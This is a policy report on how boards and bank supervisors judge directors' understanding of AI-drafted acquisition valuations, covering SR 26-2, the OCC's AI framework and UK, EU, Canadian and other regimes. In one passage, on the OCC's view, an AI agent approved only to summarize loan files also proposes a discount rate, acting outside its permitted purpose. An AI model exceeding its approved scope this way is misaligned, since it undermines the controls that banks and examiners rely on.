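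Caveats are easily lost in a summary. A language model might reduce the better page to "The target is worth about $1,667 million, above the proposed price", which is the same as the poor page. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 language-model summaries of scientific research with the original texts. Many of the summaries stated findings more broadly than the researchers had, even when the models were told to be accurate. The language-model summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such generalizations. Results may differ for board papers, and newer models may do better.

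Barnard and Lindenmuth warn that AI tools can also miss atypical contract provisions or misdescribe complicated ones. If the target's largest customer can end its contract when the target changes owners, a summary that calls the contract "standard" omits the clause that matters most to the deal.

Before sending the papers, the company secretary can run the page through the tools directors use and check whether the summary still includes the range, the customer and the 22 unread contracts. The deal team can also put each caveat in the same sentence as the figure it qualifies, which makes the caveat harder to drop, though probably not impossible. Directors should read a one-page valuation themselves and use summaries only for the appendices.

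### Questions directors can ask

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| What exactly does this figure measure? | Whether it is the value to any buyer or to this company, and whether it includes debt, a control premium or merger savings |
| Which assumption are you least sure of? | One assumption, the evidence for it and the value if it is wrong. "We are comfortable with all of them" is a poor answer |
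| What did you think the business was worth before you saw the AI's figure? | A dated estimate and the reason for any change since |
| How does this company differ from those used to test the tool? | Specific differences, such as its size or dependence on one customer, and their likely effect |
| Which results are not in this paper? | The number of runs, their range and why the team discarded any |
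| Who has read the documents that the AI summarized? | Names, and a list of what nobody has read |
| What would have made you advise against the deal? | A price or a fact, preferably one the team wrote down before it began |
| What do you earn if we say no? | The adviser's fee with and without a deal, and any effect on managers' pay |

A good answer can include "I don't know". An analyst who says she does not know whether the customer will renew helps the board more than one who reads out the agent's reasons for expecting a renewal. The board then has to decide whether to wait until she finds out.

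Someone can use a language model to prepare fluent answers to all these questions, so directors should also ask to see the dated estimate and the log of runs, which they can check.

### Remedies for missing expertise

An outside expert is the most direct remedy, because she can spend days on one valuation. The board should decide which expertise it lacks. A valuer can challenge the 9 percent discount rate, while someone who tests AI systems can find out whether the asking price influenced the agent. Few people can do both well. The expert needs access to the files and runs, and she should say which AI tools she used, because two advisers who rely on the same language model may make the same mistake.

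A technically skilled director costs less per deal and is already on the board when managers choose the software, months before a vote. She can tell when an answer is evasive. But her colleagues may stop asking questions because they assume she has checked the model, which she has no time to do. She may also have the wrong expertise, since a former software executive may never have built a discounted cash flow model.

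General training seems like the obvious answer, since 65 percent of board members in the Norwegian survey described their technical understanding of AI as basic, limited or nonexistent. Directors elsewhere may not recognize gaps in their own understanding. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), a survey of 625 leaders, found that boards were confident in their understanding of AI but chief executives were less convinced.

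A short training course can make people perform worse when they use AI. McGlauflin (2023) describes a Boston Consulting Group experiment in which some participants received 30 minutes of training on ChatGPT, including its limitations. On a business problem, their performance fell further than that of untrained participants because they had become overconfident. The experiment used 2023 technology and a short course, so it is not an argument against all training.

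Practice with feedback is more promising. A board could spend an afternoon reviewing a valuation page for an old deal whose outcome it knows, after someone has put three mistakes in the page, such as the one-off insurance payment. Directors would learn which kinds of mistake they miss, and the company would learn whether its page helps them spot mistakes. For an unusually large purchase, the board would still need to hire an expert.

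## How do American bank supervisors judge whether a board understands enough?

If the buyer is a bank, its directors may have to explain an AI valuation to a supervisor even when the deal goes well and no shareholder sues. American supervisors infer how well a board understood a decision from the papers it received, the questions it asked and what managers did in response. They do not test directors' knowledge or publish a list of what a director must know about a model.

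A bank's charter determines its supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*) and share that work with the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own banks. That role matters for deal advice because a large group often puts its investment bankers in a separate securities firm that the OCC does not supervise.

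### What the 2011 guidance asked of boards

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the main American guidance on model risk for fifteen years. It made the board and senior management responsible for a bank-wide approach to model risk. The board could delegate the work to senior managers, who were to report regularly on significant model risks, including the combined risk from several models. Directors were to keep model risk within the limits they were willing to accept. They or their delegates were to approve the bank's model policies and review them every year.

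None of this required a director to know how a decision tree works. Suppose a board learned that 30 of the bank's 400 models were overdue for validation and that 12 of those 30 used the same house-price forecast. The directors could ask how much the bank would lose if the forecast was wrong, and order the overdue validations.

The people providing "effective challenge" did need to understand the models. The term means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The board had to make sure that the bank employed such people and that managers listened to them.

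### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. It keeps the idea of effective challenge. Its governance section covers policies, internal audit, a list of the bank's models and clear responsibilities, but gives no task to the board of directors.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Sets the approach with senior management, receives regular reports and keeps model risk within its limits | No stated role |
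| What counts as a model | A quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Independence of validators | Some independence from developers, which separate reporting lines could support | Enough to stay objective. The rigor of the review matters more than the bank's organization chart |
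| Main audience | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

A smaller bank may still fall within SR 26-2 if it has many complex models or does business that community banks normally don't.

The agencies also state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 will not result in supervisory criticism, a formal finding that a bank must correct something. In a footnote, they add that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the legal term for conduct that endangers a bank. An examiner therefore can't cite a bank just for skipping the validation that SR 26-2 describes. She would have to show, for example, that relying on an untested model to buy another lender endangered the bank.

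The principle is older than SR 26-2. An existing OCC regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also bars examiners from issuing formal findings merely because a bank departed from guidance. But banks had treated the 2011 guidance as more than advice. In ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025), the American Bankers Association lists model risk guidance as an example of regulation that banks were already "subject to".

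The OCC withdrew its examination manual on models the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Examiners and banks now have to work out what "complex" means. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, expects some banks to drop many models from their inventories and advises them to wait until the first examinations show how supervisors interpret the word.

### Other standards for bank boards

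SR 26-2 does not mention boards, but directors still have other duties. The OCC's standards for the boards of certain large banks, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), cover active oversight of management, independent judgment, training for all directors and self-assessment. Under these standards, directors may rely on reports from the bank's risk managers and internal auditors when questioning or opposing a management proposal.

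In 2021, the Federal Reserve issued separate guidance on effective boards, SR 21-3, for holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It describes a board that sets a clear direction, holds senior managers accountable and supports the independence of risk managers and auditors. Such a board also tells managers what information it needs instead of accepting whatever they send.

The point about information is the most useful for judging an AI valuation, because a director can refuse to vote until managers improve an inadequate board paper.

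### Which valuations SR 26-2 covers

Under the definition of a model, some deal work is easy to classify and some is not. The agencies do not discuss deal valuations, so the classifications below are inferences from the definition and the exclusions.

| Valuation method | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees that predict a price multiple | Yes | They turn data into an estimate by a statistical method, and they are not generative AI |
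| Peers' median multiple times earnings, in a spreadsheet | Probably not | The guidance excludes simple arithmetic |
| A DCF built by an analyst | Unclear | Its discount rate comes from financial theory, but the calculation may not be complex |
| A DCF written by a language model | Probably not | The guidance excludes generative AI and agents |
| A statistical model whose code a language model wrote | Probably yes | The finished model works the same way whoever wrote the code |

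Whether a DCF counts as simple arithmetic probably depends on its size. Dividing $100 million by the gap between a discount rate and a growth rate is simple, even though theory explains why it works. A bank valuing another bank may forecast loan losses, deposits and interest income under several interest rate paths, which is much harder to call simple. The model that forecasts the loan losses may be covered separately, even if the spreadsheet that adds everything up is not.

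The exclusion of generative AI also makes it unclear whether SR 26-2 covers a DCF written by a language model. A growth rate chosen by the agent comes from generative AI and falls outside the guidance, but if the agent only enters an analyst's assumptions into a standard formula, the result is no different from an ordinary spreadsheet. The agencies explain the exclusion by calling these technologies new and fast-changing. They leave each bank's risk management to decide which controls are suitable, so a bank that uses an agent still needs controls.

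For models within its scope, SR 26-2 ties the rigor of the checks to the model's purpose and the size of the decisions it influences. A bank may use a deal model only once every few years, but a single use could lead it to commit hundreds of millions of dollars.

Deals also move quickly. The agencies accept that a bank with an urgent business need may have to use a model before anyone has validated it. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and consider limiting use of the model. Those people surely include directors who are about to vote on a price.

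### A binding rule for home valuations

One kind of automated valuation has a binding rule. Since October 1, 2025, mortgage lenders have had to maintain quality controls on the models they use to value a borrower's main home in credit decisions. Six federal agencies, including the three bank supervisors, adopted the rule in 2024. The lender's controls must:

- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
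- protect against manipulation of data
- seek to avoid conflicts of interest
- require random sample testing and reviews
- comply with laws against discrimination

The rule sets no minimum accuracy for models and does not cover company valuations. But the sample tests can give a bank's board results it can act on. For example, if 30 of 200 sampled valuations were more than 10 percent above an appraiser's figure, the directors could ask whether the errors were concentrated in one region and whether the bank had lent too much there.

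Nothing comparable exists for acquisitions, partly because they are so rare. A lender can check a sample of its thousands of home valuations, but a bank might buy only two companies in a decade, which is too few to sample.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issued on November 4, introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative AI and agents that SR 26-2 leaves out. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specific to AI.

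Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that, under Executive Order 14434, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they previously called artificial intelligence. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC applies the term to technologies within the existing statutory definition of AI. The term therefore includes a chatbot that summarizes contracts, and does not imply that banks have machines more capable than people. The OCC says it used such technology to help prepare the framework.

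The OCC's framework groups 16 components into six pillars. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* describes each pillar. The last column applies the pillars to an agent that values acquisition targets, an example the OCC does not give.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for a valuation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank allows the system to do | It may draft a DCF but not recommend a price |
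| Risk | What happens if the output is wrong | The bank overpays and cannot undo the purchase |
| Control | Which safeguards prevent harmful or unauthorized actions | It can open the data room but not customers' accounts |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive reports its serious mistakes to the board |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect a failure and recover | Analysts can complete the valuation without it |
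| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | A validator repeats the tests after the supplier updates the model |

According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners reviewing oversight look at who sets the bank's risk appetite, who is accountable, and whether leaders and the board receive appropriate reports. SR 11-7 set similar expectations.

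The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do. Law firms still recommend that banks prepare for the questions, because examiners will have the framework to refer to.

### Where a valuation tool fits in the tiers

Examiners can sort each use of AI into one of four tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) gives the OCC's examples.

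| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly with at least some autonomy, is hard to reverse and has a large impact | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions |
| 2. High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision, with people monitoring it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages to customers sent by an agent |
| 3. Moderate | Supports a reversible decision, uses few sensitive data and needs a person's approval | Summaries for internal credit memos, agent-assisted research |
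| 4. Low | Has no access to customer or financial data and takes no direct action | General questions from employees |

An agent that drafts the valuation for a board's vote on an acquisition seems to belong in Tier 2. The examples don't include deal valuation, so this is an inference from the closest one, AI-assisted underwriting, where software also influences an expensive decision that people formally make.

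Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors used to set the tiers: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and where the system came from. For most valuation agents, autonomy points to a lower tier because the agent can't sign anything, but the other six factors point to a higher one. The purchase is large and hard to undo, the seller's files are confidential, nobody can fully explain the output and an outside supplier built the language model.

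A bank could argue for Tier 3 because an analyst approves every figure before directors see it. The argument is stronger for a tool that only searches for possible targets, because that resembles agent-assisted research. Software that revalues collateral and immediately approves loans against it would probably be in Tier 1.

A tool's tier can also change without any change to its software. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's view that a tool approved for internal research may need further review before it becomes "decision-relevant". A research tool becomes decision-relevant when a deal team pastes its estimate into a board paper. The OCC adds that examiners may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. An example would be an agent that has permission to summarize loan files but also proposes a reasonable discount rate.

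### Whether human review is more than a click

The argument for Tier 3 holds only if the analyst's review is real. National Law Review reports that the OCC expects a reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the system does. Crowell & Moring quotes the OCC's warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click".

In an acquisition, there may be no one who has all four. The analyst has the expertise and the files but can't stop the deal. The directors can stop it, but they lack the time and training to check 140 files. The review is of little use unless the analyst's objections reach the directors before they vote. If the finance chief removes the objections from the board paper, the directors can't act on the problem she found, and the bank has no effective reviewer.

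A reviewer's capacity can be checked with simple arithmetic. An analyst who approves the agent's summaries of 140 loan files in an hour spends about 26 seconds on each. Greenberg Traurig notes that approving large volumes of output can undermine oversight.

The record of approvals is harder to interpret. If the analyst accepted all 140 summaries, either the agent did well or she did not read them. A bank can test whether she reads them by slipping in ten summaries with known mistakes and counting how many she catches. An examiner would learn more from that result than from a policy that requires human approval.

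### How an examination could proceed

Suppose a national bank with $60 billion in assets and $6 billion of capital is buying a smaller lender for $900 million in cash. An AI agent read the lender's loan files and drafted the valuation. No public document describes exactly this kind of examination, but official materials and press reports show most of the steps.

Examiners first find out where the bank uses AI. In June 2026, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report, quoted a source as saying that AI came up in every bank examination. Supervisors were asking banks to map their AI use in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. A deal team's AI agent could be missing from such a map because the team works in secret and uses the agent only occasionally.

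State examiners have a guide for this step, which their national organization, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published on September 16, 2026. The guide includes opening questions, documents to request, procedures for reviewing governance and an optional worksheet for rating the risk of each use, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*. If a bank claims to use no AI, examiners could still ask for its lists of software, suppliers and approved tools, because a supplier may have added AI in a routine update, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*.

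States can decide how much of the playbook to use. Alabama will include it in scheduled examinations from 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*. Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that Connecticut's banking department has issued its own guidance and plans to review senior managers' involvement in AI. These efforts matter most for small banks, which SR 26-2 largely leaves out.

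Steptoe suggests that a bank be ready to show examiners its risk assessments, limits on what an AI agent may do alone, test results, procedures for overriding the agent and records of past incidents. For the acquisition, examiners would also want the board paper, the minutes and the validator's report.

Supervisors then talk to people at the bank. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, described what the three federal agencies were asking about AI agents: what limits banks set, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace the agents' decisions and how banks can shut them down. The questions focused on cybersecurity, and the agencies were still gathering information, not giving banks instructions. An examiner could ask the same questions about a valuation agent, although shutting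 it down would not undo a deal the bank had already signed.

These are the signs an examiner might look for in the example:

| Evidence | Suggests that the board understood enough | Suggests that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| List of AI uses | Includes the agent, its owner and its limits | The examiner's question is how the risk department learns about the agent |
| Board paper | Gives a range and names the assumption that matters most | Gives one figure and describes the tool as proven |
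| Minutes | A director asked why forecast loan losses were below the lender's five-year average, and managers returned with a lower value | "The board discussed the valuation and approved the transaction" |
| Interviews with directors | They can explain what would make the deal a mistake | They refer every question to the finance chief |
| Interview with the validator | She can name an objection that changed the price or delayed the vote | Nobody consulted her until after the vote |

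Each sign can mislead. Lawyers often keep minutes short in case of a lawsuit, so a bland sentence does not prove that nobody asked questions. Managers can also prepare directors for interviews or script a question for the minutes. An examiner can get more reliable evidence by following one objection through the whole record. If the validator wrote that the agent had ignored overdue loans, the examiner can check whether the board paper mentions them, whether a director raised them and whether the offer changed. A board that considered the objection and kept the price for a stated reason would also pass.

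### What examiners can do about a weakness

Examiners can raise a concern informally or issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal finding of a problem that the bank must fix. More serious problems can lead to an enforcement order. For banks under the OCC and the FDIC, a rule that took effect on November 2, 2026 raised the standard for issuing an MRA. According to Crowell & Moring, an MRA now requires either an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's test of material financial risk. The Federal Reserve has its own principles on the subject.

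A poorly tested valuation agent probably breaks no banking law, so the examiner would have to show material financial risk. If the lender in the example is worth only $720 million, the bank will overpay by $180 million, or 3 percent of its $6 billion of capital. The excess is recorded as goodwill, an accounting asset that supervisors subtract from a bank's capital, so the bank's capital falls immediately. But an examiner might find it hard to call 3 percent material. The case would be much stronger if the bank made the same percentage error on a $3 billion purchase, which would cost it $600 million, or 10 percent of its capital.

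Crowell & Moring notes that the financial-risk criteria may support an MRA before a loss occurs. But to use them before the vote, the examiner would need to know about the deal and have reason to think the valuation was badly wrong, which is harder than showing that nobody had tested the agent.

Examiners can act more easily under the home-valuation rule, because a lender that never samples its automated valuations has violated a regulation, whatever the financial effect. This may also become harder. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the OCC has proposed dividing violations into "substantive" and "technical" ones so that supervisors can concentrate on the substantive ones.

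If the target is another bank, supervisors also review the merger, and the law requires them to consider the banks' financial and managerial resources and future prospects. An agency that doubts the valuation can ask for more information before it approves the merger, without issuing an MRA. It would not have this opportunity if the bank bought a small software company and the purchase needed no approval.

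### The dispute over lighter supervision

Supporters of the changes argue that examiners spent too much time on paperwork. According to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*, past examinations were often a "check-the-box" exercise, and the reforms shift the focus toward real financial risks. The OCC (2026) presented the new model guidance as a way to reduce unnecessary burden. If a bank has to validate every small model every year, it may keep using an old spreadsheet because replacing it with a better valuation model costs too much.

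The American Bankers Association argued in 2025 that the model guidance predated the technology and needed updating. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC wants its technology examinations to distinguish badly managed adoption from controlled trials. An example of a controlled trial is running an agent alongside the analysts on an old deal, which puts no money at risk.

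Opponents argue that examiners are losing the ability to act early. In October 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the agencies to withdraw the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, she warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks, though her main concern was cyberattacks. The agencies have also lost experienced examiners to layoffs and retirements, as Mondaq's review of 2025 notes, so fewer people can exercise the judgment that the new approach depends on.

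*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, criticizes SR 26-2 for not settling who governs AI agents. The commentary's test is whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each agent in a critical process. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried. He argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure that such systems operate safely.

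Examination reports are confidential, so outsiders can rarely check which side is right. Silicon Valley Bank is an exception, because the Federal Reserve published many of its supervisory documents after the bank failed in March 2023. The case involved a model, though not an AI valuation. The bank owned long-term bonds that would lose value if interest rates rose. In 2022 its managers changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which reduced the measured risk even though the bank still held the bonds.

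Examiners formally criticized the Silicon Valley Bank board's oversight of risk in May 2022, and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks and that the board had not held them accountable. Supporters of a higher bar for issuing findings can argue from those 31 that more criticism does not make a bank safer. Opponents can cite the review's conclusion that supervisors were too slow to make the bank fix its problems, partly because of a shift toward less assertive supervision.

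For deal valuations, the opponents have the better argument about timing, because a bank can correct an untested model cheaply before signing a deal, but the financial harm becomes obvious only afterward. The supporters are right that a complete file can hide a bad valuation, so returning to yearly reviews of every model would not help much either. Letting examiners require an independent check of the largest deals, and ignore the rest, would address both concerns.

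The agencies have not settled their approach to generative AI. In April 2026 they said they would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. In May, Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it does not appear to have been published by the end of November. The FDIC's request that month concerned its technology examinations. Banks outside the OCC's authority therefore have no federal framework specific to a valuation written by a language model, and their examiners must rely on general standards for safe banking.

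## How do supervisors outside the United States test a board's understanding?

Some supervisors outside the United States expect bank directors themselves to understand their bank's models, whereas the American guidance of April 2026 does not state a role for the board. They check this in three ways. British supervisors make named people answerable for models. The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses whether each director knows enough to hold office. Supervisors in Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland look at whether the bank understands the model.

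None of these supervisors appears to have a rule specifically about AI valuations of acquisitions, so how their tests would apply to one is an inference. The bank from the previous section has $6 billion of capital and is paying $900 million for a smaller lender that an AI agent valued. Suppose it were based in each of these places.

### Who answers for the model

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published the main British document, *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), in 2023. SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and applies to British banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Other banks can choose to follow it. It does not cover London branches of foreign banks.

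The board approves the bank's model policy and sets a "model risk appetite", the level and types of model risk the bank will accept. The appetite should include limits on error. For example, the board could bar managers from basing an offer on a model whose median error on past deals exceeds 20 percent. Managers regularly report how the bank's models compare with those limits. The bank also assesses itself against SS1/23 at least once a year and gives the board the results.

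The PRA expects directors to challenge the outputs of the bank's most important models and to understand four things about them. The examples here are invented.

| What directors should understand | Example for the purchase |
|---|---|
| What the model can and cannot do | The agent can summarize loan files but cannot tell whether a borrower has hidden debts |
| The conditions in which it should perform acceptably | The loan-loss model learned from years when interest rates were below 3 percent, and they are now 5 percent |
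| What happens if it performs badly | Extra losses of 1 percent on $8 billion of loans would cost $80 million, or 9 percent of the price |
| What protects the bank if that happens | Analysts can value the largest loans by hand before the bank signs |

A director can learn all this without knowing how a language model works, but she needs to know more than that someone validated it.

An AI agent's valuation probably falls within *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). Its principles apply regardless of technology and cover models used for strategic decisions, which surely include buying another lender. The PRA's definition of a model doesn't exclude generative AI, and it includes methods that use expert judgment as an input or produce words instead of numbers. Even if the bank argued that its valuation was only a spreadsheet, the PRA asks banks to consider similar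 controls for complex calculations that materially affect decisions. It also expects more model risk when people can't explain a model in non-technical terms or easily reproduce its results, which are both common problems with agents.

SS1/23 also covers changes that people make to a model's output. In *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an article from the consultancy Grant Thornton, Lagan reports that the PRA expects banks to ask whether repeated adjustments point to a flaw in the model. If analysts lower the agent's growth rate in every deal, the bank should find out why the rate is always too high. Lagan also describes an April 2026 amendment that extended SS1/23 to models used in stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe downturn. The bank's forecast of losses on the acquired loans would probably feed into those tests.

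Buying the software from a supplier doesn't reduce these duties. The bank has to make sure the supplier's model has passed validation to the bank's own standards, check that the supplier's data and assumptions are relevant, and keep comparing the model's predictions with the bank's own results. A bank that makes an acquisition every five years would struggle to keep up that comparison because it would have few results to use.

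Under the senior managers regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager at a British bank has a written statement of responsibilities, and SS1/23 requires one of them to have overall responsibility for managing model risk. Gerken and Wallis (2026) wrote in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, a letter to bank chief executives, that supervisors would keep engaging with these managers to monitor progress. The manager at the example bank would need to be able to explain what limits the board set, what the validator found and why the bank still went ahead.

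If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalize the manager responsible for that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says one of the first problems with AI is identifying which manager is responsible. In the example, the finance chief presents the valuation, the risk chief oversees models, and the technology chief bought the software. The chair and the heads of the main board committees are also senior managers. Other non-executive directors generally are not, but they have to follow basic conduct rules.

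A case involving TSB, a British bank, shows what "reasonable steps" can mean. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former technology chief, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case did not involve valuation or AI, but a finance chief who accepted a supplier's word that its AI agent worked would be open to similar criticism.

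Penalties of this kind are rare. Mondaq's *The King’s Speech* reported in May 2026 that regulators had brought no cases under the Duty of Responsibility, which lets them hold senior managers responsible for breaches in their areas. The PRA fined Abarca under a conduct rule instead. The government also wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. The Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026) describes a first round of changes, which keep the principle that senior leaders are accountable. Far fewer roles would need enhanced checks by regulators under proposals in the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026).

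Managers have little guidance on how much they need to know about AI. Regulation Tomorrow reports that a committee of British MPs asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of 2026 what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. In October the FCA published examples of good and bad practice. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the examples explain little about what regulators expect. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* partly supports him. It reports that the FCA praised managers who took reasonable steps to understand AI risks and sought expertise where needed. A finance chief could not learn from this whether testing an agent on eight old deals is enough.

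### Whether directors are fit for office

The ECB decides whether directors of the euro area's largest banks may hold office, and national authorities do the same for smaller banks. The ECB described its approach in a December 2021 guide to "fit and proper" assessments. The EU's banking and securities authorities issued joint guidelines on directors' suitability the same year. The EU amended the underlying banking directive in 2024, so newer versions of these documents may apply to a current appointment.

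The assessment covers experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, available time and what the person adds to the board. Under the 2021 guide, the ECB normally presumes that a non-executive director has enough experience after three recent years in senior management, and a chief executive after ten years in banking or finance. A bank can still nominate someone with less experience for a good reason, such as expertise the board lacks, so it could appoint a computer scientist who has never run a bank.

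The bank submits a résumé, a detailed questionnaire and its own assessment of the candidate. The ECB also interviews candidates, particularly those who will be chief executive or chair, and can hold a second interview about specific concerns. If the candidate has a gap in her knowledge, the ECB can approve her on condition that she takes training.

Directors also have to know enough as a group. The joint guidelines include a template for a matrix in which the bank records who has which skills, in areas such as accounting, risk management, and information technology and security. One technically skilled director can therefore fill a gap in the matrix, even if her colleagues can't follow her objections to the agent's valuation.

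Neither 2021 document makes AI knowledge a separate requirement, so it counts only indirectly. Since January 2025, an EU law on digital resilience has required financial firms' directors to maintain enough knowledge to understand and assess technology risks. The law mostly covers system failures and cyberattacks, so a director could comply without knowing how an AI agent chooses a discount rate. Crisanto and colleagues suggested in 2024 that authorities clarify what expertise they expect from financial firms that expand AI use in their core business.

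Supervisors' recent questions to euro area banks are also mostly about resilience. Khaleej Times quotes a source as saying that banks had to map their AI use and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remained at some banks. These questions test the bank's preparations rather than what individual directors know.

The other weakness of a fitness test is its timing. A director who took office in 2021 passed hers before ChatGPT existed. The ECB can reassess her if new facts raise doubts about her suitability. An ordinary acquisition would probably not raise enough doubt, but a large loss might if interviews then showed that nobody on the board could say what the valuation had assumed.

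### Whether the bank understands the model

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of its model guideline, E-23, in September 2025. It takes effect on May 1, 2027, and covers AI models at federally supervised banks and insurers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, whose paper came out a few days before the final version, report that in the 2023 draft OSFI expected validators to make sure a model was understandable to "relevant stakeholders". Those stakeholders would seem to include directors who vote on a price that comes from a model.

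OSFI and a Canadian research institute suggested in 2023 that the right level of explanation depends on what needs explaining, the audience, the stakes and the model's complexity. The purchase would use up to 15 percent of the bank's capital and relies on a very complex model, so the board would need a thorough explanation in terms directors can follow.

The United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule, requiring banks to fully understand any model they buy from a supplier. This would probably rule out most commercial language models. A bank might argue that its valuation model is the discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis, and that the agent only helped write it. That argument would be convincing only if analysts traced every assumption and could rebuild the valuation without the agent. Doing this would reduce the work the agent saves, but the bank would understand the price it was paying.

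Japan's Financial Services Agency is more lenient. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it accepts that banks may have to validate a supplier's model using the best information available. A Japanese bank could therefore test the agent from the outside and state what it could not check.

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, reported in its 2024 guidance on AI that it had assessed explainability in more depth when firms had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It considered what drove an application's results and how the application behaved in different conditions. A listed bank has to justify a $900 million purchase to its investors, so the valuation would seem to call for this closer assessment. The bank could prepare by testing how much the valuation falls when loan losses rise.

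In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines that would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk. MAS cannot hold a bank's board to the guidelines until it issues a final version.

A supervisor who asks whether a bank understands a model will seldom get a simple yes or no. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the answer may be "yes, to a certain extent", and that how much understanding is enough depends on the context and on who is assessing the model. Two examiners could therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent.

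### What supervisors have found at banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) gives the most specific published findings. The PRA reviewed how banks govern AI and machine learning but did not state how many banks it examined. It presented the results to 21 firms in October 2025, according to the PRA's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025).

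Some banks' records contradicted their own policies. A policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while the bank's list of models rated some as low. Missing or inaccurate entries also left banks with an incomplete view of their total model risk, so directors would get a reassuring report because of a clerical mistake. The PRA also found that banks monitored AI models too infrequently, and suggested that every six months may not be enough for a model that keeps updating itself. Monitoring policies generally lacked numerical limits, so it was unclear how bad a model's results had to be before someone acted.

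The PRA also warned that explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME are likely to mislead when a model's inputs are related to one another, as a company's growth and profit margin often are. Researchers tested four tools on four kinds of model, knowing the true importance of each input. In two of the 16 combinations, the tool ranked the 35th most important input second. A board paper that included such a ranking could lead directors to question the wrong assumption.

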